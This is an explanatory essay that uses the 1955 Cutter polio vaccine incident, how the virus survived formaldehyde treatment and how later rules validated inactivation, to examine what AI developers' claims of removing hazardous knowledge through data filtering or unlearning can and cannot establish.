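# Verifying that hazardous content was removed from an AI model before release, with the 1955 Cutter polio vaccine incident as a precedent

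## The 1955 vaccine failure and the parallel claim about AI models

The Cutter incident was an outbreak of polio in the United States in the spring of 1955, caused by a vaccine against the disease. Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh had developed the vaccine from poliovirus inactivated with formaldehyde, which meant the virus could no longer infect but still provoked immunity. Six companies obtained licences to make it, and some of the vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, still contained live virus. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, note that the vaccine had passed the required safety tests.

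Some AI developers now similarly say that they removed dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, from a model before releasing it. The products have little in common, but in both cases the maker says that a process has removed a hazard users cannot see.

### From licence to recall

In 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the vaccine, ran a field trial in which about half a million children received it. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, which the Surgeon General made public in June 1955, contains a calendar of what followed. On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had analysed the trial for the Foundation, announced in Ann Arbor that the vaccine was safe and effective. A group of consultants met there the same day and agreed unanimously that the evidence warranted licensing.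 The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare issued the six licences later that day.

Only two of the six companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, had supplied vaccine for the trial. Cutter had also made trial lots (batches made, tested and released as one unit), and they had passed the tests, but the Foundation used the two largest producers to reduce variability. The good result was therefore direct evidence about Parke Davis's and Lilly's vaccine, but it was evidence about Cutter's only on the assumption that Cutter made the vaccine the same way and equally well.

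On 12 and 13 April the Laboratory of Biologics Control, the government laboratory responsible for vaccines, released the first 13 lots. Four were from Cutter, two from Lilly, two from Pitman-Moore and five from Parke Davis. The laboratory could release them this quickly because the companies had been sending records and samples since January, and it cleared most lots based on the maker's written record. By 27 April it had released 40 lots, and doctors and school clinics had given nearly five million first injections.

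The Public Health Service received the first report on 25 April, of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. A second report came at noon on 26 April from the Napa Valley in California, also about a child who had received Cutter vaccine about a week earlier. Four more arrived that evening from widely separated parts of California. After a telephone conference with advisers on 27 April, the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. The company agreed, and in less than an hour it had told all its distributors to recover unused vaccine. The National Institutes of Health sent two experts to the Berkeley plant the same day.

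The recall came two days after the first report, based on six cases. Officials acted without waiting for laboratory proof of live virus because some of these places had no other polio cases, the intervals since vaccination were similar, and paralysis tended to begin where the vaccine had been injected.

On 28 April the Surgeon General set up a Poliomyelitis Surveillance Unit at the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, now the CDC. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a later account of the unit's work, says it began with two young epidemiologists and a secretary. *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) reports that by November, 42 officers had worked on polio full time or stood ready to, and more than 40 laboratories were examining specimens. States reported every case of polio in a vaccinated person, and the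 unit tabulated the cases by lot number so that it could link two cases from the same lot even if they occurred a thousand miles apart.

Vaccination with the other companies' products went on for another ten days. Advisers who met on 29 and 30 April thought this was justified, although the government stopped clearing new lots. By then there were 17 paralytic cases among children given Cutter vaccine. But on 7 May Scheele recommended that the whole country suspend vaccination while scientists inspected the plants one by one. Some accounts date the suspension to 8 May, when he gave a fuller statement. The government again cleared the Parke Davis vaccine already on the market on 13 May, Lilly's on 15 May, and Wyeth's and Pitman-Moore's on 1 June. In the last week of May, the government and all six firms agreed on amended requirements with more testing for live virus, including a test on samples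 from the final containers.

Because of the delay, far fewer children were vaccinated than planned. Time magazine reported that 6.5 million had received the vaccine by late August, against the 20 million in the original plan.

### How the makers produced the vaccine

Manufacturers grew monkey kidney cells in culture and infected them with poliovirus, which multiplied and spilled into the surrounding fluid. They filtered out the cell debris, added formaldehyde, and kept the mixture warm for several days. *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a short history from the American Association of Immunologists, traces the method to Salk's laboratory, where Salk grew the virus on monkey kidney cells, killed it with formaldehyde, and injected it into monkeys before trying it on people.

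There are three types of poliovirus, and immunity to one does not reliably protect against the others, so each company made three preparations and mixed them. Kumar, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs*, name the strains in Salk's vaccine as Mahoney for type 1, MEFI for type 2 and Saukett for type 3. All are dangerous wild viruses, and plants had to grow them in quantity before killing them. The same basic steps are still used. In the modern version that Kumar and colleagues describe, purified virus passes through a fine filter and then spends 13 days at 37°C in a weak formaldehyde solution.

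Formaldehyde reacts with the virus's proteins and genetic material and links parts of them together. The virus can then no longer enter a cell and multiply, but enough of its outer surface keeps its shape for the immune system to learn to recognise it. Makers could not simply use a great deal of formaldehyde and leave it for months, because too harsh a treatment damages the surface and the vaccine stops working. They also had to avoid treating the virus so mildly that some of it stayed live. Salk's procedure was meant to fall between these extremes, with a wide safety margin, and the makers relied on a calculated rate of killing to judge when no live virus was left.

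Two kinds of test were supposed to catch failures. In the tissue culture test, technicians put vaccine samples on living monkey kidney cells and watched for signs of infection. In the monkey test, they injected the animals and looked for paralysis or damage. The Public Health Service explained in June 1955 that the safety tests were meant to detect gross contamination after an accident in the plant and live virus that had survived the treatment. Its officials had assumed that the process itself provided most of the safety.

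### Counting the harm

Official estimates from 1955 put the number of people who received Cutter vaccine before the recall at 401,000 to 409,000. The fullest count from that year, which Langmuir and colleagues presented in November, was 204 cases of polio associated with the vaccine and 11 deaths. Of the 204 cases, 158 involved paralysis. Vaccinated people accounted for 79 cases. The other 125 were in unvaccinated people, of whom 105 were family members of the vaccinated and 20 were others in the community. Vaccinated children had passed live virus to their siblings and parents, and 6 of the 11 deaths were among these unvaccinated contacts.

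Later accounts give other numbers that are hard to reconcile. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed over 250 cases to Cutter's vaccine. Two recent articles that mention the incident briefly, *Vaccine Hesitancy* and *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden*, add very large numbers of mild infections.

| Account | People harmed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Langmuir and colleagues, November 1955 | 204 cases, 158 of them paralytic | 11 |
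| *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* | 260 cases (94 vaccinated, 126 family, 40 community) | – |
| Kumar and colleagues | 164 paralysed, 220,000 infections | 10 |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 164 severely paralysed, at least 220,000 people exposed | 10 |
| *Vaccine Hesitancy* | 200 permanently disabled, 70,000 mild cases | 10 |
| *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* | 200 children with some paralysis, 40,000 cases in all | 10 |

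The totals differ partly because of when people stopped counting. The 1955 figures include vaccinated people only if they fell ill before 1 June and family members only if they fell ill before 15 June, and the surveillance unit stopped taking reports of community cases on 1 August. In October, Nathanson and Hall (1955) warned in *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis* that results from laboratories and follow-up muscle examinations were still coming in and might add a small number of cases. The rise from 204 to 260 fits that warning. Langmuir and colleagues also expected deletions, which may explain why the death count fell from 11 to 10.

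Different definitions explain more of the discrepancy. The totals of 204 and 260 include everyone diagnosed with polio, paralysed or not, whereas 164 includes only the paralysed and is close to the November 1955 figure of 158. The figure of 200 paralysed is harder to explain. A writer may have mistaken the total of 204, which included 46 people without paralysis, for the number paralysed, but this is a guess.

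The tens of thousands of mild infections are estimates, because nobody could have counted them. Most people who catch polio have a brief feverish illness or no symptoms, and in 1955 the surveillance unit accepted a case only when the state's polio reporting officer had classified it as genuine polio and had supplied the dates, the place and the maker of the vaccine. In households where a relative came down with polio, some of the vaccinated children had been slightly ill in the two weeks after their injection, which was some sign at the time of a wider problem. The published estimates start from about 120,000 doses containing live virus and assume that some share of the recipients caught a mild infection. A share of one third gives 40,000 infections, and a share of nearly 60 percent gives 70,000. The figure of 220,000 seems to be the same 120,000 plus 100,000 household contacts, which would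 make it a count of people exposed, as Dhawan and colleagues describe it, rather than of infections.

The 1955 count is preferable for most purposes because it was published with its counting rules and tables. It is probably a little low.

### Tying the cases to the vaccine

Some children were bound to develop polio after vaccination by coincidence. Polio was a common disease, its season was beginning in the southern states, and five million children had just had an injection. The epidemiologists also lacked a proper comparison group, because almost every child in the school grades that the clinics served had received the vaccine. Nathanson and Hall cautioned that the data did not amount to a controlled study.

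As a substitute, the Public Health Service used each area's median polio rate over the previous five years to estimate how many cases to expect among vaccinated first and second graders. It expected 5 cases among children given Cutter vaccine in the school clinics, and 35 were reported. For Lilly's vaccine it expected 24, and 29 were reported, a difference well within chance. The method is crude, since polio varies widely from year to year, but a bad year would not easily explain why cases were seven times the expected number with one company's vaccine and close to it with another's.

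The timing of the cases was more specific evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Paralysis began 5 to 20 days after injection with Cutter vaccine, with the median on the ninth day. David Bodian of Johns Hopkins University had recently injected live type 1 poliovirus into the calves of 32 monkeys, and the timing of their paralysis was distributed much like that of the Cutter cases. Children in California were vaccinated slightly before children in Idaho, and the California cases came correspondingly earlier. Among family members, paralysis began later, mostly 8 to 28 days after the child's injection, which is about two incubation periods, one for the child and another for the relative.

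The site of the first paralysis also pointed to the vaccine. In natural polio, there is no reason for paralysis to start in the arm that a doctor injected two weeks earlier. By late May, investigators had complete records on 55 paralysed recipients of Cutter vaccine, and in 43 of them (78 percent) the first paralysis was in the injected limb. In Bodian's monkeys the figure was 23 of 32 (72 percent), and among paralysed children who had received Lilly's vaccine it was 1 of 10. As more records came in, the Cutter proportion fell to 40 of 61 paralytic cases (66 percent) by November, but it remained close to that of the monkeys.

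Another possible explanation for the limb finding was that an injection into muscle may bring on paralysis in a child who already has a silent polio infection, regardless of what the syringe contains. The Public Health Service rejected this explanation because of where the cases occurred. If injections were provoking paralysis, cases should have clustered where natural polio was already circulating. No such cluster appeared in the southern states, where polio was present and very large numbers of children had received Lilly's vaccine. Cases did appear in Idaho, where doctors were seeing no other polio. Dhawan and colleagues put Idaho's usual total for April to June at 11 cases. In 1955 it was 88, and investigators attributed 84 of those to the vaccine.

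The lot numbers narrowed the source further. Cutter had bottled its vaccine in 17 numbered sub-lots drawn from eight production lots, and Nathanson and Hall calculated the rate of associated cases for each. Two production lots had rates of 132 and 78 per 100,000 injections, while the other six were below 15. Those two lots supplied less than a third of the injections (about 124,000 of 405,000) but accounted for 138 of the 168 cases with a known lot. They are also the likely origin of the figure of 120,000 contaminated doses. A child's risk depended heavily on which Cutter lot the clinic had received, and neither a polio season nor a needle effect would produce that pattern.

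Laboratory confirmation came last, in a government report of August 1955 that Time summarised. The government said that its laboratories had isolated live type 1 virus from three of the six sub-lots with abnormally high numbers of cases, and had found the same type in the stools of 59 out of 60 patients linked to them. Dhawan and colleagues give a higher figure for the vaccine, seven lots out of eight. The government ruled out contamination after manufacture and testing and concluded that the inactivation had been inadequate, but the investigators could not establish exactly why.

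Together, this evidence is about as strong as observational evidence gets, and later writers have not seriously disputed it. The same methods gave a less clear answer for Wyeth Laboratories, another of the six companies. Recipients of Wyeth's vaccine at school clinics had 11 cases where 2 were expected, and a handful of Maryland cases, in vaccinated children and their contacts, were all traced to one lot. Langmuir and colleagues thought coincidence was unlikely. Yet the government's laboratory and several independent ones tested that lot extensively, in tissue culture and in monkeys, and found no live virus. Wyeth withdrew what was left of the lot, and the question of whether it had caused the cases stayed open.

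When only six cases were known, some epidemiologists reasoned from the short intervals between vaccination and illness that many more children must already be incubating the disease. They predicted 100, 200 or even 500 cases among the vaccinated, and there were 79. In mid-May they predicted 100 or more cases among family contacts, and there were 105. By the time anyone could detect the failure, most of the harm was already under way, and the recall could only limit it.

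### The claim about AI models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, hold what it has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining, when they run the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests. The model learns facts during training, but the weights do not store them as entries that someone could look up and delete.

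Companies release models in two main ways. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send questions over the internet, so the company can monitor how people use the model, change it or switch it off. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them, run them privately and train them further. Cutter could telephone its distributors to recall its vaccine, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

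Pretraining text contains some hazardous content, meaning material that would significantly help someone cause serious harm, and a model may learn from it. Developers describe two ways to remove it. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data before training. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer holds or uses the chosen knowledge.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. In its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company wrote that during pretraining it had "filtered out certain harmful data" relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The claim covers only some harmful data, and it describes the filtering of the training text without establishing what hazardous information the finished models contain. Similarly, a manufacturer in 1955 could have truthfully written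 that a lot of vaccine had spent the prescribed number of days in formaldehyde even if the lot still contained live virus.

Someone who downloads gpt-oss can prompt the models at length but does not receive their training data, the documents the filter removed, or those it missed. A doctor with a vial of Cutter vaccine in April 1955 was in much the same position, holding a licensed product with no way to tell a good lot from a bad one. Both cases raise the question of how anyone but the maker can know that the process was finished.

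## Why the virus was believed dead when it was not

In 1955, polio vaccine makers killed the virus with formaldehyde, but they could measure its decline for only the first two or three days. After that, too little live virus remained for the routine measurement to detect, so they relied on a calculation that extrapolated from the earlier measurements to judge when the process was finished. Extrapolating this way works if the unmeasured part of a process follows the same rule as the measured part, but in some lots of vaccine it did not.

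### Measuring the dying virus

*Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, by three statisticians at the National Institutes of Health (Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, 1956), describes how the measurement worked and how it could mislead. A technician took a sample of the fluid, made four successive tenfold dilutions, and put 0.5 cc of each into ten bottles of monkey kidney cells. The titre is the dilution at which half the bottles become infected, and the amount of virus that infects half of them counts as one infectious dose. If 0.5 cc of a fluid still infects half the bottles after a millionfold dilution, the titre is 1,000,000, and every half a millionth of a cc of the original fluid contains one infectious dose. Makers began the formaldehyde treatment only when a pool of virus had a titre of at least 1,000,000.

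The titre falls so far that its logarithm is easier to work with. A titre of 1,000,000 has a logarithm of 6, a titre of 1 has a logarithm of 0, and each drop of one unit means a tenth as much live virus.

The test's practical limit was a titre of 1, which Salk called the base line, where an undiluted 0.5 cc sample infects only half the bottles. Below that, most samples show no virus, although the fluid may still be dangerous. For example, samples of fluid with one infectious dose in every 50 cc would infect fewer than 1 bottle in 100. A laboratory can detect lower concentrations if it tests much larger volumes or concentrates the fluid first.

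### Salk's straight line

When Salk plotted the logarithm of the titre against time, the points for the first two or three days lay close to a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the same proportion of the surviving virus dies each hour. Salk wrote that this made it possible to predict "rather precisely" when a preparation would be free of living virus.

There was a theoretical reason to expect the line to continue. If one molecule of formaldehyde is enough to inactivate one virus particle, and there is far more formaldehyde than virus, every surviving particle has the same chance of being inactivated in the next hour, however long it has already lasted. The logarithm of the titre then falls at a constant rate. Cornfield and colleagues note that this relationship is common in chemistry but holds only in a homogeneous mixture, where every particle is equally exposed.

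Their worked example begins with a titre of 1,000,000 that falls to 1 in two and a half days. The logarithm drops by 6 in 2.5 days, or 2.4 a day, so:

log titre = 6 − 2.4 × days

After six days the formula gives 6 − 14.4 = −8.4, which corresponds to one infectious dose in about 125 million cc. Each injection was 1 cc, and by 27 April 1955 the government had released 10.5 million cc of vaccine from all makers. If inactivation had followed the line and every lot had spent six days in formaldehyde, it would have taken about twelve times that amount to expect a single infectious dose.

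Salk wanted a larger margin of safety than this. In *Formaldehyde treatment and safety testing of experimental poliomyelitis vaccines* (1954), Salk, Krech and colleagues advised continuing treatment for three times as long as the titre took to reach the base line. With this, they wrote, "the margin of safety which guarantees absolute safety has been assured." In the worked example, the rule means seven and a half days of treatment and a predicted level of one infectious dose in 500 billion cc. No laboratory could have checked that figure, which came entirely from the slope of the line over the first few days.

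The National Foundation's Vaccine Advisory Committee used similar language when it approved the field trial in April 1954. In a statement that the Public Health Service reprinted, the committee said the possibility of live virus in vaccine that met the requirements had fallen below what any practicable laboratory procedure could measure. In March, two of the first six experimental lots that the government's laboratory tested had failed for live virus, and another two had failed the manufacturer's own tests. The committee put off the trial for four weeks, and the next ten batches all tested clean.

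### How a small protected group defeats the calculation

Cornfield and colleagues then changed one assumption. They supposed that a very small group of virus particles was shielded from the formaldehyde, perhaps by bits of tissue, and did not die at all. They gave the exposed virus the same starting titre and rate of decline as before, and gave the protected virus a constant titre of 0.01. The total is:

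titre = 10^(6 − 2.4 × days) + 0.01

The extra 0.01 makes no visible difference for the first two and a half days. The titre is 15.86 instead of 15.85 on day 2 and 1.01 instead of 1 at the base line, and testing ten bottles per dilution cannot detect gaps that small. After that, nearly all the remaining live virus is protected virus. The level settles at one infectious dose per 50 cc, whether the treatment lasts six days or sixty. At six days, the fluid contains 2.5 million times more live virus than the straight line predicts.

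Cornfield and colleagues print the protected share of virus particles as 1 in 1,000,000, but their own titres (0.01 against 1,000,000) make it 1 in 100 million. If one particle in a million had been protected, the curve would have levelled off at the base line, and somebody would have noticed routine samples infecting half the bottles day after day. A share of one in 100 million is small enough to go undetected in those samples but large enough to put an infectious dose into roughly every fiftieth injection.

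In another of their examples, no virus is fully protected, but about 6 percent of it dies more slowly. Most of the virus falls about 250-fold each day, as before, while the slow part falls about 30-fold. While the live virus can still be measured, this lot looks worse than the one with the protected group, because its curve bends and after two days it holds around six times as much live virus. Yet at day 6 it has one infectious dose per 5,000 cc, 100 times less than the other lot. Anyone choosing between the two lots based on the early measurements would have picked the more dangerous one.

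| Time in formaldehyde | All virus equally exposed | Tiny group fully protected | Part of the virus dies slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.03 cc | 0.03 cc | 0.006 cc |
| 2.5 days | 0.5 cc | 0.5 cc | 0.03 cc |
| 4 days | 2,000 cc | 49 cc | 6 cc |
| 6 days | 125 million cc | 50 cc | 5,000 cc |
| 7.5 days | 500 billion cc | 50 cc | 820,000 cc |

The table shows the volume of fluid that contains one infectious dose, so a larger number means safer fluid. Cornfield and colleagues give the figures for day 6, and the other rows follow from their starting titres and rates.

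Salk's rule of three would have worked fairly well for the slow virus. That lot takes about 3.3 days to reach the base line, so under the rule it would have stayed in formaldehyde for almost ten days, by which time the same arithmetic gives one infectious dose in roughly two billion cc. A generous margin of time protects against a process that runs slower than expected, but not against a residue that the process cannot reach. The early part of the curve does not show which of these problems a lot has.

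### One manufacturer's curves

Cornfield and colleagues called these invented examples highly oversimplified. To find out what happened in practice, they examined five successive lots from one unnamed manufacturer. The lots were made up of 104 single-strain components, each produced and tested separately. Twelve of the components still contained live virus in the first test after treatment, when inactivation was supposed to be complete.

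The statisticians took the early inactivation curves for all 12 failures and for 17 passes picked haphazardly from the 92. They fitted a parabola, log titre = a + bt + ct², to each of the 29 curves, where t is the time in hours. The coefficient c is zero if the decline is straight and positive if it slows over time, in which case extending a straight line underestimates the remaining virus. They then calculated the curved part, ct², at 50 hours.

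In 26 of the 29 curves, more live virus remained at 50 hours than the straight part of the curve would give. Among the components that passed, the difference averaged 0.75 on a log10 scale, or more than five times as much live virus. So for this manufacturer, the line was usually not straight even over the period that people could observe.

However, an inspector who had only the early curves could not have told which components would turn out to contain live virus. The bending averaged 0.66 for the failures, slightly less than for the passes, and varied widely in both groups, from −1.59 to 1.86 among the failures and from −1.25 to 2.00 among the passes.

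These data come from a single company and include only a small number of curves. Some of the 17 passes may also have contained live virus that the test missed, which would blur any real difference between the groups. The curves may still carry useful information in some cases, but on this evidence they were not the reliable guide that Salk's argument depended on.

Other makers had similar problems. The Public Health Service reviewed all the makers' records in May 1955 and reported that inactivation "did not always follow the predicted course" and that tests fairly often found live virus after the expected end of treatment. Cornfield and colleagues mention lots that were still infectious after nine days in formaldehyde, longer than Salk's rule required in their worked example. The Public Health Service concluded that makers would have to rely more on sensitive tests for very small amounts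 of surviving virus.

### What may have shielded the virus

In most of the physical explanations, the fluid was not uniform and formaldehyde could not reach some of the virus.

Writers most often attribute the virus's survival to tissue debris. A virus particle inside a fragment of monkey kidney cell that had slipped through the filter might hardly meet the formaldehyde at all. *Antiviral Inactivated Vaccines*, a 2025 review by Guedes-da-Silva, Roncaglia-Pereira and colleagues of how such vaccines are made, states that later studies showed debris had prevented adequate exposure. The investigators of 1955 were not willing to be so definite. Debris is a plausible cause and probably the leading one, but it is harder to show that it was responsible in the particular Cutter lots that paralysed children.

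Virus particles can also stick together, and those on the outside of a clump would shield those in the middle from the formaldehyde. Filtering breaks up or removes clumps and debris, but even in properly filtered fluid, particles can settle and clump again if the company stores it before adding the formaldehyde.

Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the episode, identified a change in the method of filtration as the key manufacturing flaw and found it at more than one company. Prabhu (2021) reports this in *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review of the book. Another reviewer, John Treanor (2006) of the University of Rochester, writes that makers had switched to glass filters at a critical step in processing the fluid from the cell cultures. Treanor calls the change seemingly trivial and its enormous consequences the most unpredictable part of the story. A filter that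 lets more debris through would create the kind of protected group that Cornfield and colleagues had imagined.

M. V. Veldee argued in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1955 that much of the virus was embedded in a gelatinous protein that even the finest filters could not remove, and that formaldehyde might harden this material around it. Embedded virus could not attach to cells in a culture bottle, so the tissue culture test would miss it. In a living body, enzymes might dissolve the coating and release the virus. If this were right, the treatment would have hidden live virus from the test as well as failing to kill it, and testing larger samples would not have helped much. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against the idea.

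The choice of strain made any surviving virus more dangerous, though it did not cause the virus to survive. Treanor lists the use of an extremely virulent starting virus for one of the three types among the causes of the disaster. The live virus that laboratories recovered from Cutter's vaccine was type 1, for which Salk's vaccine used the Mahoney strain. The same amount of live virus from a milder strain would presumably have paralysed fewer people.

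### The dispute over what went wrong at Cutter

According to TIME's *Cutter Verdict*, the Public Health Service's *Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine Produced by the Cutter Laboratories*, dated 25 August 1955, blamed both inadequate inactivation, which investigators could not fully explain, and "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests. Cutter's public relations staff prepared a statement calling this a complete vindication. Surgeon General Scheele disagreed, saying the report was neither favourable nor unfavourable. Asked if Cutter had been sloppy, he said there was no evidence the company had done anything "to short cut or be sloppy deliberately", which leaves open whether it had been unintentionally careless.

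Salk held that the method was sound and stressed that the makers had departed from it. Some evidence supports him. Prabhu reports that the two companies that supplied the field trial followed a 55-page protocol written by Salk, while the commercial makers had a five-page document that left them plenty of room to vary the process. The trial vaccine had been safe. Julius Youngner, a scientist from Salk's laboratory, visited Cutter's plant and was dismayed by the disorder there.

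But departures at one company do not explain why so many others had difficulty. According to Offit, all five companies whose vaccine reached the public had trouble reproducing the straight line. Yet government scientists who visited two of them, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore, in May 1955 judged their manufacturing techniques and professional competence excellent. That month, the director of the National Institutes of Health reported that two makers had recently begun to get inconsistent results after a long series of lots that met every requirement. The failures in March 1954 also count against Salk's position, because they came before the commercial companies had their shorter instructions.

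A general flaw in the method does not explain why Cutter's vaccine did so much more harm than anyone else's. According to Prabhu's summary, Offit attributes the difference to several additional features of Cutter's process and circumstances. Offit found no callous negligence. Cutter's own safety testers had injected the vaccine into their children, and a jury later found that the company had not been negligent. Cutter's lots also differed from one another, with two of the eight accounting for most of the cases. If the company's whole process had been hopeless, the other six should have been worse.

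The two explanations are more compatible than the people who argued over them allowed. Cutter probably made the vaccine less carefully or less suitably than some of its competitors, but the straight-line method gave it no way to find this out. A company could change a filter, or leave its virus standing too long, and still see a normal-looking curve for two and a half days. Salk may have been right that vaccine made exactly as instructed would have been safe, but the makers still needed a way to tell when a departure from the instructions mattered, and the early curve could not provide one. Treanor adds that the manufacturers did not completely understand the inactivation procedure, so they were poorly placed to judge which changes were trivial.

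### How makers validate inactivation now

Later rules kept Salk's measurements but no longer relied on them alone. The FDA's *Additional Standards for Viral Vaccines* (1996), the American regulations as of April that year, addresses the problem of shielded virus by requiring filtration. The maker had to filter the fluid no more than 72 hours before inactivation began, which limited the time in which particles could settle or clump. It had to filter again during inactivation, after the titre reached the base line and before taking the first safety sample. It could omit this second filtration only for strains no more virulent in monkeys than the MEF-1 strain of type 2.

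The maker still had to measure the titre at least three times during treatment to show the rate of decline, but it also had to look for live virus in the part of the process where Salk had relied on extrapolation. While the fluid was still warm and in formaldehyde, the maker took two samples at least three days apart, each equal to at least 1,500 human doses, and tested both on monkey kidney cells. Technicians watched the cultures for 14 days and transferred some of the fluid to fresh cells twice, to catch slow-growing virus they might have missed. In the example with the protected group, a 1,500 cc sample would contain about 30 infectious doses, compared with a hundredth of a dose in the 0.5 cc sample used for the routine measurement.

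If a batch failed, the maker could filter it again, return it to the formaldehyde for at least three more days and repeat the tests. If it failed again, it could not be used in vaccine. The repeated filtering is important because more time alone would not inactivate virus that the formaldehyde could not reach.

The FDA also required each company to show that its method was "consistently effective in the hands of the manufacturer" over a series of lots. The agency allowed a lot to be released only if it was one of five in a row made by the same process, all free of detectable live virus.

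Manufacturers now generally purify the virus before inactivating it. The Egyptian Drug Authority's assessment of one current vaccine lists concentration and purification before inactivation, and two further filtration steps after it. Guedes-da-Silva and colleagues stress that validation must show both that the virus is dead and that enough of its structure survives to produce immunity.

The World Health Organization first issued its own requirements for inactivated polio vaccine in 1959, and regulators now use their successor, *Recommendations to assure the quality, safety and efficacy of poliomyelitis vaccines (inactivated)*. WHO (2025) assessed a vaccine made at Bilthoven in the Netherlands against these recommendations. Some of the recommended tests require laboratories to handle live poliovirus, which has become difficult as the world approaches eradication. WHO noted in a later amendment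 that few laboratories have the high-containment facilities this work now requires.

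## What "removed" can mean for an AI model

When vaccine makers called the virus inactivated, they meant that none of it could still infect anyone. "Removed" is less definite for an AI model, and a developer who uses the word could be making any of four claims:

- the data claim, that it took the hazardous documents out of the training data
- the retraining claim, that the finished model is as if it had never seen those documents
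- the capability claim, that the model cannot do the dangerous task
- the output claim, that the model does not show the knowledge when someone asks for it

OpenAI's statement that it filtered certain harmful data before training gpt-oss is a claim about the training data, although some readers will probably take it as a claim about what the model can do.

### One recipe, four claims

Suppose a baker called Orla Tennick invented a plum bread whose dough rests overnight in cold cider. Forty web pages give the recipe, and a developer wants to remove the recipe from its model.

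If the developer trains the model on everything and then deletes the 40 pages from its archive, the data claim is true of the archive. But the model is unchanged, and the other three claims are false. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes deleting a source record from removing its influence.

If the developer deletes the pages before training, the data claim and the retraining claim are both true. But the model has still learned from thousands of other bread recipes and perhaps an article on cider doughs. If someone asks it for a plum bread with a sharp, cidery crumb, it might produce something very close to Tennick's, and then the capability claim is false.

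The developer could also train on all 40 pages and then fine-tune the model to decline any question about Tennick. The output claim would then be true, at least for people who ask in the ways the developer expected, but the other three would be false. A cruder method might make the model produce gibberish whenever bread comes up. The model could no longer give anyone the recipe, but the retraining claim would be false, because a model trained without the 40 pages would still write sensibly about bread.

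The claim that a model lacks a hazardous capability can be true even when nobody has removed anything. A small model trained only once on a single hazardous page, among billions of other pages, may have learned nothing useful from it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The retraining claim has a standard mathematical definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out as follows. D is the full training data, F is the part to forget (here the 40 pages), and R is everything else. Train(D) is the model that results from training on D, and Unlearn is the treatment that the developer applies to it. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F:

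distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The weights start at random values and document order varies, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. If the two distributions are the same, nobody who receives a model can tell which way the developer made it, whatever they ask it or do to its weights.

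The approximate version allows two tolerances, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set S of possible models:

Pr[treated model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[treated model is in S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is the constant, about 2.718. S could be the set of all models that print Tennick's recipe on request. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a fixed extra allowance. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

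If 20 percent of retrained models would print the recipe, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the treated model must print it with a probability between about 17 and 23 percent. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the probability could be anywhere from about 1 to 96 percent, so the guarantee rules out very little. δ matters most for things a retrained model would never do. Even if no retrained model would print the recipe, the treatment may produce one that does, with a probability of up to δ.

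Yoon and colleagues point out that researchers can also use other measures of distance, and can compare either the models' weights or their behaviour. A comparison of behaviour depends on the prompts chosen, and two models could answer all of them alike but diverge after further training.

### Why the comparison is seldom available

Retraining is the reference standard because documents that never entered training cannot have affected the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call it the "gold standard", but that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models because the developer has to discard all its earlier training. Outside auditors have the further problem that they usually have no access to the company's training data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu,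 Tan and colleagues, 2025).

Some methods offer guarantees with less computation, but they rarely suit large models. One of them, SISA, divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training, so that the developer can restart from a copy that the unwanted documents never influenced. The developer has to plan for this before training, and researchers have mostly applied it to the later training of language models rather than to pretraining. Formal guarantees with stated values of ε and δ are also hard to obtain. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to get one, but it needs so much random noise that the model can become much less useful. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls such certificates impractical for large language models.

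Qiu and colleagues therefore propose instead that the model should no longer memorise the unwanted content but should keep everything else. This is easier to test, but it gives up the comparison that made the original definition precise. Yoon and colleagues would rather have developers name a stand-in for the retrained model, such as a smaller model trained without the data or the last copy saved before the data was added. This is reasonable for documents added late in training, but if hazardous text is scattered throughout pretraining, there may be no earlier copy to use.

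Data filtering avoids this difficulty. A developer that filters before training releases the same model that the definition uses as its reference, so the retraining claim is true by construction. But the claim covers only the documents that the filter caught, and the model may have learned the same content from a document that the filter missed.

### Forgetting documents and forgetting a subject

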